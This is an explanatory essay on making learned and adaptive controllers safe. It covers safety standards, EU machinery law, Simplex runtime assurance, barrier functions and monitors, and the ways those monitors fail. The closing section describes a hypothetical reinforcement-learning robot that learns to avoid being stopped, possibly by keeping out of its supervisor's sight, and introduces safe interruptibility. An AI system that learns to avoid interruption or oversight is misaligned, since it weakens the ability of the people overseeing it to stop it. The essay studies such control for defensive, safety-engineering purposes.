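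These limits also mean that the controller can fully compensate only for heat losses up to 2.2 times the normal value, so a tank in a freezing garage might stay lukewarm. The lower limit matters because somebody may repair the insulation after *k* has fallen to 0.010. The water would then heat towards 73 °C until the update rule corrected *k*. The Homeostat had the same problem when Ashby removed the glass fibre to which it had adapted. Without a lower limit, a controller that had adapted to an even larger loss could overheat the water after the repair.

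Returning to fixed settings is useful when something looks wrong. If the error stays large for an hour, the tank's controller can go back to a *k* of 0.015 and light a warning lamp. The water will then be at 60 °C with good insulation and at 52 °C without it. This works because the household can tolerate either temperature.

A damaged aircraft is a harder case, because a controller with fixed settings may no longer be able to fly it. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers an adaptive controller that takes over only after damage. He thinks that nobody could certify an automatic switch between the two controllers, and that pilots would never use a manual one. The X-15 accident somewhat supports his doubt about pilots, although Adams needed to switch an adaptive controller off, not on.

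Limits and fixed settings don't help if the tank's sensor hangs in the air. The measured *x* is then zero, so the heater warms the tank by 0.8 °C a minute whatever the value of *k*, and the tank still needs its separate cut-out. The cut-out's limit must also stay fixed. If it rose a little after every false trip, the household would have fewer interruptions, but the limit would eventually be too high to protect them.

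Duplicating the adaptive controller would not remove the need for the cut-out. The MH-96 had two channels for most of its functions, and NASA judged it highly reliable over its 65 flights, including the last, in which Adams died. Pilots generally did not notice when an electronic part failed, partly because the gain adjusted itself to compensate. But both channels used the same rule for raising the gain, so any flaw in it would affect both. An aircraft cannot simply be switched off in flight, so its separate protection has to include another controller that can fly it. This is the idea behind runtime assurance.

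## What safety standards and law require of learned controllers

A manufacturer who wants to use a trained network to protect people from a machine has to convince an assessor that the network is safe enough. Assessors usually work from a standard, and for software the basic one is Part 3 of IEC 61508. Its current edition, from 2010, contains an entry about AI that is narrower than engineers often say. They often describe the edition as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above.

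### One row in a table

Part 3 lists techniques for designing software and grades each one for each SIL. Row 5 of the software architecture table is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that this technique is graded "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), it is "neither recommended nor not recommended". A developer may still use a technique graded "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor.

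The neighbouring rows cover ways of coping with faults, such as detecting them, retrying a failed operation or reconfiguring the system while it runs, so row 5 seems to concern software that diagnoses and corrects faults. On the tank, this would include a program that detected limescale on the sensor and adjusted the reading, but not a network that controlled the heating. Part 7 of the standard supports this interpretation. It recommends AI for forecasting and correcting faults because the rules can come directly from the specification and engineers can check them against it, which fits an expert system with hand-written rules better than a network trained on data.

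Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read row 5 more broadly and conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They list properties that AI may make harder to achieve, including correctness with respect to the specification, understandability, predictable behaviour and a testable design. These concerns apply equally to a network that controls the heater. Their reading goes beyond the row's wording but is close to the standard's practical effect, because a developer who avoids row 5 still has to satisfy the rest of Part 3, which assumes that people wrote a specification and then wrote code to match it.

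### Counting a network's errors

Braband and Schäbe suggest a way around this difficulty. The required SIL depends on what happens if the controller fails, so it is the same for a network as for a relay. Engineers normally treat software errors as systematic, but Braband and Schäbe treat a trained model's errors as statistical. The model will give some wrong answers, and the probability of a dangerous one counts toward the allowance for random failures.

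Suppose a network decides when the tank's cut-out should trip. A SIL 2 function may fail on up to 1% of demands. The hardware accounts for 0.5%, which leaves 0.5% for the network. If the network detects overheating in all of *N* independent tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/*N* of such cases. Meeting the 0.5% limit therefore takes about 600 tests without a miss. At SIL 4, with half the allowance left for the network, it takes about 60,000 tests.

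These numbers are manageable, but they are valid only if the tests resemble the overheating that occurs in use. If every test heats the water slowly, another 600 will not reveal that the network misses a fast rise. Braband and Schäbe illustrate the problem with four well-known data sets with nearly identical summary statistics, although one follows a curve and another depends on a single extreme point. An engineer who looked only at the statistics would think the same straight line fitted all four.

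Field experience could replace some of the analysis, but Braband and Schäbe say SIL 4 requires 300 million hours of operation without a failure. One device would take about 34,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 devices would take about three and a half years. Retraining the network would presumably restart the count.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, doubt that tables of measures for each SIL can work for machine learning at all. They propose an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. This suits systems that differ widely, but it requires more judgment from assessors, who are more likely to disagree about an argument than about whether a developer followed a table.

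### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers two example scales for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The first scale grades the technology.

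| Class | Do existing safety standards work for it? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes |
| II | Partly, and additional methods can fill the gap |
| III | No, and nobody knows methods that would fill the gap |

In effect, the scale measures how well engineers can analyse a technology. A class III technology therefore moves to class II when somebody finds a suitable method. No numerical boundary separates these two classes, so a developer and an assessor may well disagree about which applies. One product can also contain several classes. For example, the code that multiplies a network's weights may be class I, while the network itself is class II or III.

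The second scale grades the use. The examples for the tank are illustrations.

| Level | Use | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions | Network that trips the heater |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | Network that checks the cut-out for faults |
| B1 | Only during development, with automated decisions | Program that chooses the trip limit |
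| B2 | Only during development, without automated decisions | Program that suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Trained thermostat with a separate cut-out |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Network that forecasts the electricity bill |

Developers can use class I technology at any level with existing methods. At levels A1 to C, class II technology must meet additional requirements, and no adequate methods are known for class III. At level D, developers can use any class because the technology cannot affect the safety function. A system may continue learning in use only at level D.

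### Three controllers on the two scales

The fixed thermostat is not AI, so neither scale strictly applies to it. If the scales did apply, it would be class I, because an engineer chose both thresholds by hand.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition allows developers to treat some models learned from data as class I if engineers have analysed and verified them after training. The small trained network from the first section seems to qualify, because an engineer has checked it on every possible input.

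A large vision model that stops a saw when somebody's hand gets near the blade is class II or III. One difficulty is specifying what the model must do. TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians on a road, which does not settle whether somebody in a wheelchair counts or what other cases the tests should include. Some existing standards for detecting people avoid part of this problem by specifying measurable quantities, such as how many pixels must give a certain value. Developers can also formally verify parts of an AI system, but hardly all of it.

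| Controller | Class | Level if it makes the safety decision | Level in ordinary control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat | I, if the scale applied | A1 | C |
| Small verified network | Probably I | A1 | C |
| Large vision model | II or III | A1 | C, or D if it has no effect on safety |

A learned thermostat with a separate cut-out can belong at level C instead of D, because it can change how often the cut-out has to act. ISO/IEC's own example of level C is an AI technique that has this effect on a safety system. If the thermostat overheated the water once a year instead of once in ten years, the cut-out would be just as reliable each time, but it would fail to stop the overheating once in 200 years instead of once in 2,000. A separate cut-out is therefore not enough for level D unless its designers assumed from the start that the controller might misbehave often.

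The distinction matters most for systems that learn in use. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that shows operators where leaking hydrogen is likely to spread. An independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic provides the safety function, so the designers placed the predictor at level D, which they noted would let them update the model during use. But operators are supposed to act on the predictions. If a wrong prediction made them ventilate the wrong area, gas could build up until the shutdown had to act. This indirect effect would point to level C, where learning must finish before use.

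Aircraft are again the hardest case. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, describes a trial in which a neural network on an MD-11 airliner translated the pilot's usual commands into changes in engine thrust and kept learning during the flight. A network that steers an aircraft seems to belong at level A1, where the scheme allows no learning in use. That rule is sensible for a saw but less obviously right for an aircraft whose control surfaces have stopped working.

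### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC circulated a draft of the third edition in February 2025, and voting on it closed that May. Part 1 of the draft covered class I software, and class II software if developers met the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It did not cover class III software, but according to a note, SILs could apply to the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a SIL 3 computer running a class III vision model, even though the SIL would not cover whether the model recognises a hand.

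The draft of Part 3 did not match the other draft. One garbled line in IEC's scope listed classes I, II and III together and left out the condition about TS 22440. The two drafts also gave different clause numbers for the class definitions. An editing mistake seems more likely than a decision to admit class III software.

Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, when IEC still listed the standard as in development. According to its summary of changes, the scope clarifies the position of AI by "software technology class". The final text therefore keeps the classes, but the summary does not give the conditions for each one, so the draft's wording may have changed. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, though its timetable is only a rough guide, since it put the vote on the 2025 draft in early 2026. Until the new edition appears, the 2010 edition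 remains current, including row 5, which is under review according to TR 5469.

TS 22440 shares its title with TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* entered the work programme in May 2024 as a technical specification, which can set requirements. It has three parts:

- Part 1 contains the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project notice, says that engineers are to use it together with the existing safety standards.
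- Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the notice from the British standards body.
- Part 3 gives examples. The voting and comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

The specification covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI controller, and AI as a design tool. If the third edition keeps the draft's wording and appears before Part 1 of TS 22440, it will refer developers of class II software to unpublished requirements.

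### Autonomous systems and road vehicles

IEEE 7009-2024, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, covers matters that IEC 61508 leaves open. It focuses on how a system behaves when it fails and how developers can measure and test that behaviour. This is useful for learned controllers, because an engineer does not need to understand the network that interprets a robot's camera images to test whether the robot stops when the camera fails.

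ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on two other standards and applies them to AI components. The first is ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars. Sovrano and Masetti observed that it did not mention AI and so did not discourage it. The second, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the equipment is not good enough for the situation. A typical case is a vision model that overlooks a pedestrian in the rain. The Warsaw braking logic, though not AI, went wrong in much the same way.

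### Self-evolving behaviour in EU machinery law

Standards are usually voluntary, but a manufacturer who sells machines in the European Union must obey its machinery law. The current law, the Machinery Directive, dates from 2006. In 2022 Adler and Klaes pointed out that the standards supporting it did not consider machine learning for safety functions. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the directive on 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG.

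The regulation has two lists of high-risk products, Part A and Part B. An independent body must always assess Part A products before sale. Manufacturers may assess their own Part B products if they have fully applied the relevant European standards. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

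Machines of this kind must also stay within defined limits however their behaviour evolves. Similarly, the limits on the tank's adaptive gain kept the water below 80 °C however the update rule changed the gain. Limiting parameters this way is much harder in a vision model with millions of weights, because nobody can choose a range for each weight that guarantees the model will recognise a hand.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is an important uncertainty.

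| Controller in a safety function | Changes in use? | Machine learning? | In Part A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller with a fixed update rule | Yes | Disputable | Disputable |
| Vision model with frozen weights | No | Yes | Disputable |
| Network that goes on learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gowling WLG says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need independent certification. On an ordinary reading, "self-evolving" is narrower, since a frozen model does not evolve after the manufacturer installs it. The term could also cover behaviour that evolved during training, much as the European Commission counts inference during training when it defines an AI system, but then "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "machine learning". The narrow reading would leave out the frozen vision model on the saw, which may be no easier to analyse than one that keeps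 learning.

In February 2026 the UK government said it would continue to accept machines that meet the EU rules and would introduce similar measures in its regulations for Great Britain. Northern Ireland was due to implement the EU regulation by October 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act would also have applied its high-risk requirements to safety components that use AI. These requirements cover areas such as training data management, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which the requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission has until August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a *delegated act*, which adds detail to a law without reopening the whole text.

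Supporters of the change argue that one component should not need two overlapping safety assessments. Both laws contain cybersecurity rules, for example, so a manufacturer would have had to show twice, possibly against different standards, that nobody could tamper with a robot's controls. Duplicate paperwork can also leave assessors less time to examine the machine. Parts of the machinery industry lobbied for simpler rules on grounds of competitiveness, which is a reason to examine their case carefully but doesn't refute it.

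In an article in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects on worker-safety grounds to the removal of machinery from the AI Act. Its hypothetical example is a forklift truck whose AI should detect people and brake but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. ETUC argues that lawmakers did not need to remove machinery because the Act already had ways to prevent duplication. Manufacturers may use the Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one. ETUC also fears that the Commission will weaken the safeguards when it transfers them.

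ETUC overstates the immediate gap in two respects. First, it says that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, but the regulation will require independent assessment and fixed limits for self-evolving safety components from January 2027. Second, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Machinery manufacturers would therefore probably not have had to meet those duties before August 2028 anyway.

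The objection is stronger for training data. A forklift's vision model may fail because its training images included few people partly hidden by boxes. The AI Act's data rules address this kind of fault directly, while a general duty to keep the machine within safe limits leaves the manufacturer to discover it.

The forklift also shows why the wording of the delegated act matters. According to ETUC, the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs independent assessment. If the forklift's model has frozen weights, and "self-evolving" excludes such models, the forklift might not need that assessment, and the AI Act might not have protected the colleague even without the Omnibus. A delegated act that copied every AI Act safeguard but applied them only to self-evolving components would leave the same gap. The Commission could close it by including any trained model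 that performs a safety function, whether or not it keeps learning.

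## Enclosing a learned controller in a simple safety system

A manufacturer may be able to show how a machine will behave without being able to show what the trained model inside it will do. The tank's cut-out makes this possible because an engineer can check it without analysing the thermostat. A machine that cannot safely stop needs a second controller instead of a cut-out. *Runtime assurance* covers both cases. A simple, verified monitor takes control from a complex controller before the equipment crosses a safety limit.

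### The Simplex design

The best-known form of runtime assurance is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has three parts:

1. A complex controller runs the equipment most of the time. It performs well, but nobody has verified it.
2. A simpler backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it.
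3. A switch hands control to the backup while the backup can still bring the equipment back to safety.

Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, wrote that such a system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second".

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is verified. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks that the result is in order, and uses the slow program if the result is wrong or late. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

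With physical equipment, often nobody can check whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check something easier, whether the backup could still recover after the equipment carries out the command. The system rejects any command that might fail this test and accepts all others, including poor ones.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

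Engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple parts, and that the backup always runs on time and works despite every fault they have assumed. The design suits learned controllers because engineers do not have to verify the complex controller.

### Choosing the switching point

Suppose that a learned controller runs a small tank with a powerful heater, and that the water must never get hotter than 95 °C. The backup simply turns the heater off. The engineer needs three figures:

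- The heater can warm the water by up to 0.5 °C a second.
- It takes 4 seconds for the sensor to respond and the contacts to open, during which the water can warm by 2 °C.
- The heating element is hotter than the water and warms it by another 3 °C after the power goes off.

The monitor must therefore trip the heater at

95 − (0.5 × 4) − 3 = 90 °C.

A monitor set to 94 °C would correctly switch the heater off, but the water could still reach 99 °C. In the household tank, which warms by only 1 °C a minute, the same 4-second delay would add less than 0.1 °C.

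The calculation uses the heater's maximum heating rate, so it holds for any controller, and the manufacturer can retrain the network without repeating it. Changing the heater would require a new calculation. With twice the power, the water could warm by 4 °C during the delay and reach at least 97 °C.

Setting the trip point much lower would be safe but would restrict the learned controller more than necessary. Engineers therefore look for the largest region from which the backup can certainly recover. In the tank, a single temperature marks the edge of this region, but with several variables its shape can be complicated. Yang, Islam and colleagues identify the region using *barrier certificates*, which prove that the backup can keep the equipment safe from any starting point inside it. These proofs are similar to the Lyapunov argument for the adaptive tank.

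### Tests on a pendulum and a robot

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex on a pole that a motor-driven arm must keep upright. The complex controller was a small neural network trained in simulation. The monitor combined the angles and speeds of the arm and pole into one index, with 0 for perfect balance and 1 for the edge of the region from which the backup could recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1, and the network got control back only when the index fell below 0.1. This gap prevents rapid switching, like the gap between the thermostat's two thresholds.

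When a strong push disturbed the pole, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. The network ran in a separate part of the computer with no direct access to the motor. The monitor also checked that the network's outputs arrived within the 4 milliseconds available, and the slowest took 3.98.

The experiment's safety argument had one gap. A single bad command could carry the pole out of the recoverable region before the next check, so a full guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledged this but left the prediction out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem had never occurred in their tests.

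In another experiment, how far ahead the monitor predicted mattered a great deal. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a wheeled robot for tasks such as parcel delivery. It had to stay within 1 metre of its path and had two backup controllers, a faster one and a slower one that could recover from more positions. The monitor predicted the robot's position a set number of 0.05-second steps ahead and switched to a backup if the robot would leave the recoverable region.

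In 4,000 simulated runs in which the robot moved as the designers' equations predicted, looking one step ahead always kept it within the limit, even with its steering reversed for three seconds. The researchers then deliberately caused faults on the real robot. The table totals their results for three curves and three backup arrangements.

| Steps ahead | Times a backup took over | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
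|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip, so looking one step ahead was enough in the model but not on the robot. The researchers had chosen ten steps after running a more realistic simulation, so the monitor's safety depended on tests as well as proof. All three violations at ten steps happened when the robot could use both backups. The second backup was meant to improve performance, but it also added a new way to fail, since at least some of the violations followed a switch to the faster backup during a recovery.

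Finally, the researchers let a neural network drive the robot after training it to imitate another driver. With the monitor looking 12 steps ahead, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and no backup controlled it for much more than a second at a time. It is hard to tell how much the monitor helped, since the network might have stayed within a metre by itself. Running the same network over the same route without the monitor would show this. The tests with deliberate faults are better evidence for monitoring, because the controller was certainly malfunctioning and only the monitor's settings changed.

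### Control barrier functions

Simplex either leaves a command alone or replaces the controller. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. The designer chooses a quantity *b* that measures the remaining safety margin, so that *b* is positive when the equipment is safe and zero at the limit. Every command must then satisfy

rate of change of *b* ≥ −α*b*,

where α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. When the margin reaches zero, it may not shrink at all.

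For the fast-heating tank, let *b* be 90 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature reading. The 5 °C between 90 and 95 °C still allows for the delay and the leftover heat. If the heater warms the water at a rate *u*, the margin shrinks at the same rate, so the rule becomes

*u* ≤ α(90 − *T*).

Suppose that α is 0.05 per second and the learned controller keeps asking for 0.4 °C a second.

| Reading | Highest rate the rule permits | Rate the heater delivers |
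|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 1.0 °C a second (more than the heater can supply) | 0.4 °C a second |
| 80 °C | 0.5 °C a second | 0.4 °C a second |
| 85 °C | 0.25 °C a second | 0.25 °C a second |
| 88 °C | 0.1 °C a second | 0.1 °C a second |
| 90 °C | 0 | 0 |

A filter between the controller and the heater makes this correction by choosing the permitted command closest to the one requested. The learned controller remains in control throughout, and the heating stops gradually rather than abruptly.

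Sometimes the rule permits no command. Suppose a solar panel also warms the tank by 0.1 °C a second. Above 88 °C, the rule then requires the heater to cool the water, which it cannot do. Jäger and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of such filters. They add that the calculation may take unpredictably long for some types of equipment, that small fluctuations near the limit can make the commands jump back and forth, and that finding a valid function for a complicated machine with limited power is an unsolved problem. They chose Simplex partly for these reasons.

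### Three patterns in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety functions, includes both types of design among its suggestions. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, the report describes three patterns, which designers can combine.

| Pattern | Example on the tank | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A backup without AI takes over | The monitor turns the heater off at 90 °C | A safe backup exists |
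| A supervisor restricts the AI's actions | A filter limits the heating rate | Someone knows which actions are safe |
| Several models vote, or the system combines their outputs | Two of three networks must agree before the heater runs | The models make different mistakes |

The third pattern is the weakest of these when the models resemble each other. Suppose that three networks each miss 1% of dangerous situations, and the machine stops if two of them detect the danger. If their mistakes are independent, the vote misses about 0.03% of dangerous situations. If half of each network's misses are in situations that all three miss, the vote misses about 0.5%, or 17 times as many. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that design faults and correlated faults are common in learned components. It recommends redundancy from different algorithms or different types of sensor, for much the same reason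 that a relief valve protects the tank better than another cut-out.

### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

The hydrogen system, which its designers described in October 2026, is meant for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air, and the independent shutdown closes the valves at that concentration. Shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, so the forecaster is supposed to warn operators in time to slow the refuelling or increase the ventilation.

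In the first ten seconds after a leak appears, the forecaster estimates its rate by averaging the outputs of seven small neural networks, which use readings from 29 sensors. A statistical model then forecasts the concentration throughout the space, with a range of uncertainty.

On average, the estimated leak rate was wrong by 0.052 grams a second, for leaks between about 0.03 and 1.27 grams a second. The forecast concentration was wrong by 1.8 percentage points when the designers supplied the true leak rate, and by 2.5 points when the system had to estimate it. The designers compare the 1.8-point error with the sensors' accuracy of 1 point. The errors look worse when compared with the 4% limit, because with an error of 2.5 points, a forecast of 2% could mean a concentration above the limit. However, many of the test readings were well above 4%, so the typical error near the limit may be different.

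The uncertainty ranges were cautious, since those meant to contain 95% of the measured values contained 99%. But they were nearly 13 points wide on average, so a range will often include both harmless and flammable concentrations.

The forecaster severely underestimated leaks of more than 1 gram a second because it had few examples of them to learn from. Operators would get falsely reassuring forecasts during the most dangerous leaks. The automatic shutdown limits the harm, but it uses the same sensors as the forecaster, so a sensor that reads low could cause errors in both.

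All the data came from an open dataset of hydrogen releases in a channel 5.8 metres long and from simulations of the same channel. There were 26 distinct tests, and the designers kept four experiments for the final evaluation. A real ship's compartment would probably have fans and equipment that change the flow, and the designers say they would have to retrain the models for it. They have not yet built two of the safeguards in their design, a check on the incoming data and a monitor for the AI. The study is a good example of how to separate advice from protection, but it does not show that the forecasts would help a crew.

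### Data centres and fighter aircraft

Some enclosed controllers have run outside the laboratory for years. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind announced a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and in 2018 they said it was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose those with the lowest predicted use within safety limits. The local control system then checked the commands against its own limits. The AI discarded actions when its uncertainty was too high, conventional controls could take over automatically, and operators could switch the AI off at any time. The companies reported energy savings of about 30% and said they had restricted the AI to a narrower range than it could have used.

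DeepMind and the building equipment company Trane later tested a learned controller in two commercial buildings, and in 2022 reported savings of about 9% and 13%. Cooling suits this approach because temperatures change slowly, ordinary sensors measure them, and a conventional controller is already there to take over. The savings figures measure performance and give little indication of how often the safeguards had to act.

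A better test of runtime assurance is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, which fits Sha's argument, since he counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. The system works roughly as follows:

1. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard.
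2. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain.
3. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre.
4. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate frequent interruptions. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving about a dozen pilots. One was a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn in 2016, and a recording shows the aircraft recovering while he was unresponsive.

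The rescues were not counted in a controlled trial, and the people who count them developed or bought the system. Still, it is hard to see what else would have prevented the crash in the student's case. The system compares the flight path only with terrain, so it does not prevent collisions with other aircraft.

### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, who built the Homeostat, also provided what looks like a strong theoretical objection to enclosure. His *law of requisite variety*, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), relates a regulator's range of responses to the range of disturbances it faces. Suppose there are *d* possible disturbances and the regulator has *r* possible responses. If the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below

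*d*/*r*.

A monitor that can only leave a learned controller connected or disconnect it seems far too simple to regulate it, because the controller can produce a huge variety of commands. With 2 responses to 1,000 disturbances, for example, at least 500 outcomes remain.

The condition for Ashby's law no longer holds once the monitor disconnects the heater, because without power all 1,000 of the network's possible commands have the same effect. The monitor also does not need to produce one exact temperature, since any temperature up to 95 °C is acceptable. Ashby himself recognised that a passive barrier can keep disturbances out without matching them one by one.

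This reply is convincing for the monitor but not always for the backup. With its heater off, the tank needs no further control for hours, but an aircraft that has disconnected its learned controller still faces gusts, ice and engine failures. Its backup needs enough different responses to deal with them. The law therefore sets a minimum complexity for the backup, which depends on the hazards and not on the learned controller's complexity. If that minimum is high, the backup may be nearly as hard to verify as the controller it replaces.

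### Where enclosure fails

The tank's monitor works because a cheap sensor measures almost exactly the thing that causes harm. Sha describes a harder case, a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. A simple monitor can count the doses and refuse more than a set number an hour. But too much painkiller can stop a patient's breathing, and the dose that does this varies between patients. The designer can set the limit for the most sensitive patient, which leaves others in pain, or add a breathing sensor, which can fail or raise false alarms. For some hazards, such as a kitchen robot serving nuts to someone with an allergy, no simple measurement is available.

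Enclosure also fails when there is no safe backup, as with a ventilator for a patient who cannot breathe unaided. A physical failure can make even a good backup inadequate. Engineers calculate the backup's recoverable region for a working machine, and that region may shrink or disappear if a robot loses a wheel or an aircraft loses part of its tail. The monitor would then hand over control at the usual point, when the backup could no longer recover. Because the backup normally uses the same motors and control surfaces as the complex controller, a fault in one of these can disable both.

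The most difficult case is protection that relies on learned vision. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, added a rule-based monitor to a neural network that detected pedestrians for a simulated car. The rule required anything the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep that classification, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the network failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes.

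With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. In the two missed failures, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule for pedestrians never applied. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that the network must not classify a real pedestrian as a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulation, which has a record of which objects are pedestrians. A car on the road would need another reliable way to identify them, which would make the network's classification largely unnecessary.

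The same difficulty affects more ambitious systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data. It warns that perception errors carry over into the scene description that the rest of the system relies on. It recommends that components report "unknown" when the evidence is poor, which should help in fog or glare but would not have helped with the statue, because the network was confident.

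Designers can avoid some of this dependence with a cruder sensor. A forklift truck could have a laser scanner that stops it for any object in its path, whether or not the vision model recognises a person. The truck would also stop for empty boxes, which might tempt drivers to disable the scanner. If a person steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the scanner cannot detect them any earlier than the camera can.

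The remaining protection is a lower speed. If the scanner and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and the truck then slows by 3 metres per second each second, it needs about 1.3 metres to stop when travelling at 2 metres per second and 2.4 metres when travelling at 3 metres per second. Where someone could appear 1.5 metres ahead, a simple speed limit of 2 metres per second would let the truck stop in time, as long as the scanner detects the person and the brakes work.

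## When a learned system can affect its own override

The forklift's speed limit, the tank's cut-out and the monitor in a runtime assurance design all rely on the equipment behaving the same whether or not it might be stopped. Engineers rarely need to state this premise, and the tank thermostat meets it without any effort from its designer. Its two rules refer only to 58 °C, 62 °C and whether the heater is on, not to the switch on the wall. A household could switch the heater off every night for ten years without changing either rule. After each stop the thermostat heats the cold water, but it would do the same whatever had cooled it.

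### How stops change what a controller does

The tank's adaptive controller already slightly violates the premise. Suppose somebody switches off the heater at night but leaves the controller running. The water cools while the reference model stays at 60 °C, so the error is negative and the update rule lowers the gain *k*. After about five hours, *k* reaches its lower limit of 0.009. When the power returns, the water heats towards 77 °C until the update rule corrects the gain. A designer can prevent this by pausing the update rule whenever the heater is off.

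Trial-and-error learning can have a larger effect. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have earned more. Suppose a delivery robot in a warehouse learns this way. A short route earns 10 points, but it crosses a walkway where a supervisor stops the robot half the time. A stopped trip earns nothing, so the short route averages 5 points. A longer route, where nobody stops the robot, earns 7. After enough trips, the robot takes the longer route almost every time, and it would do so at any stopping rate above 30%.

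The supervisor stopped the robot to protect people on the walkway, and the program recorded zero only because the robot had delivered nothing. Nobody intended the stop as a penalty. The detour may be welcome if it keeps the robot away from people, but the same averaging would favour a route out of the supervisor's sight, or any other action that made stops rarer.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that avoid this effect. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, its own choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a learner should not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

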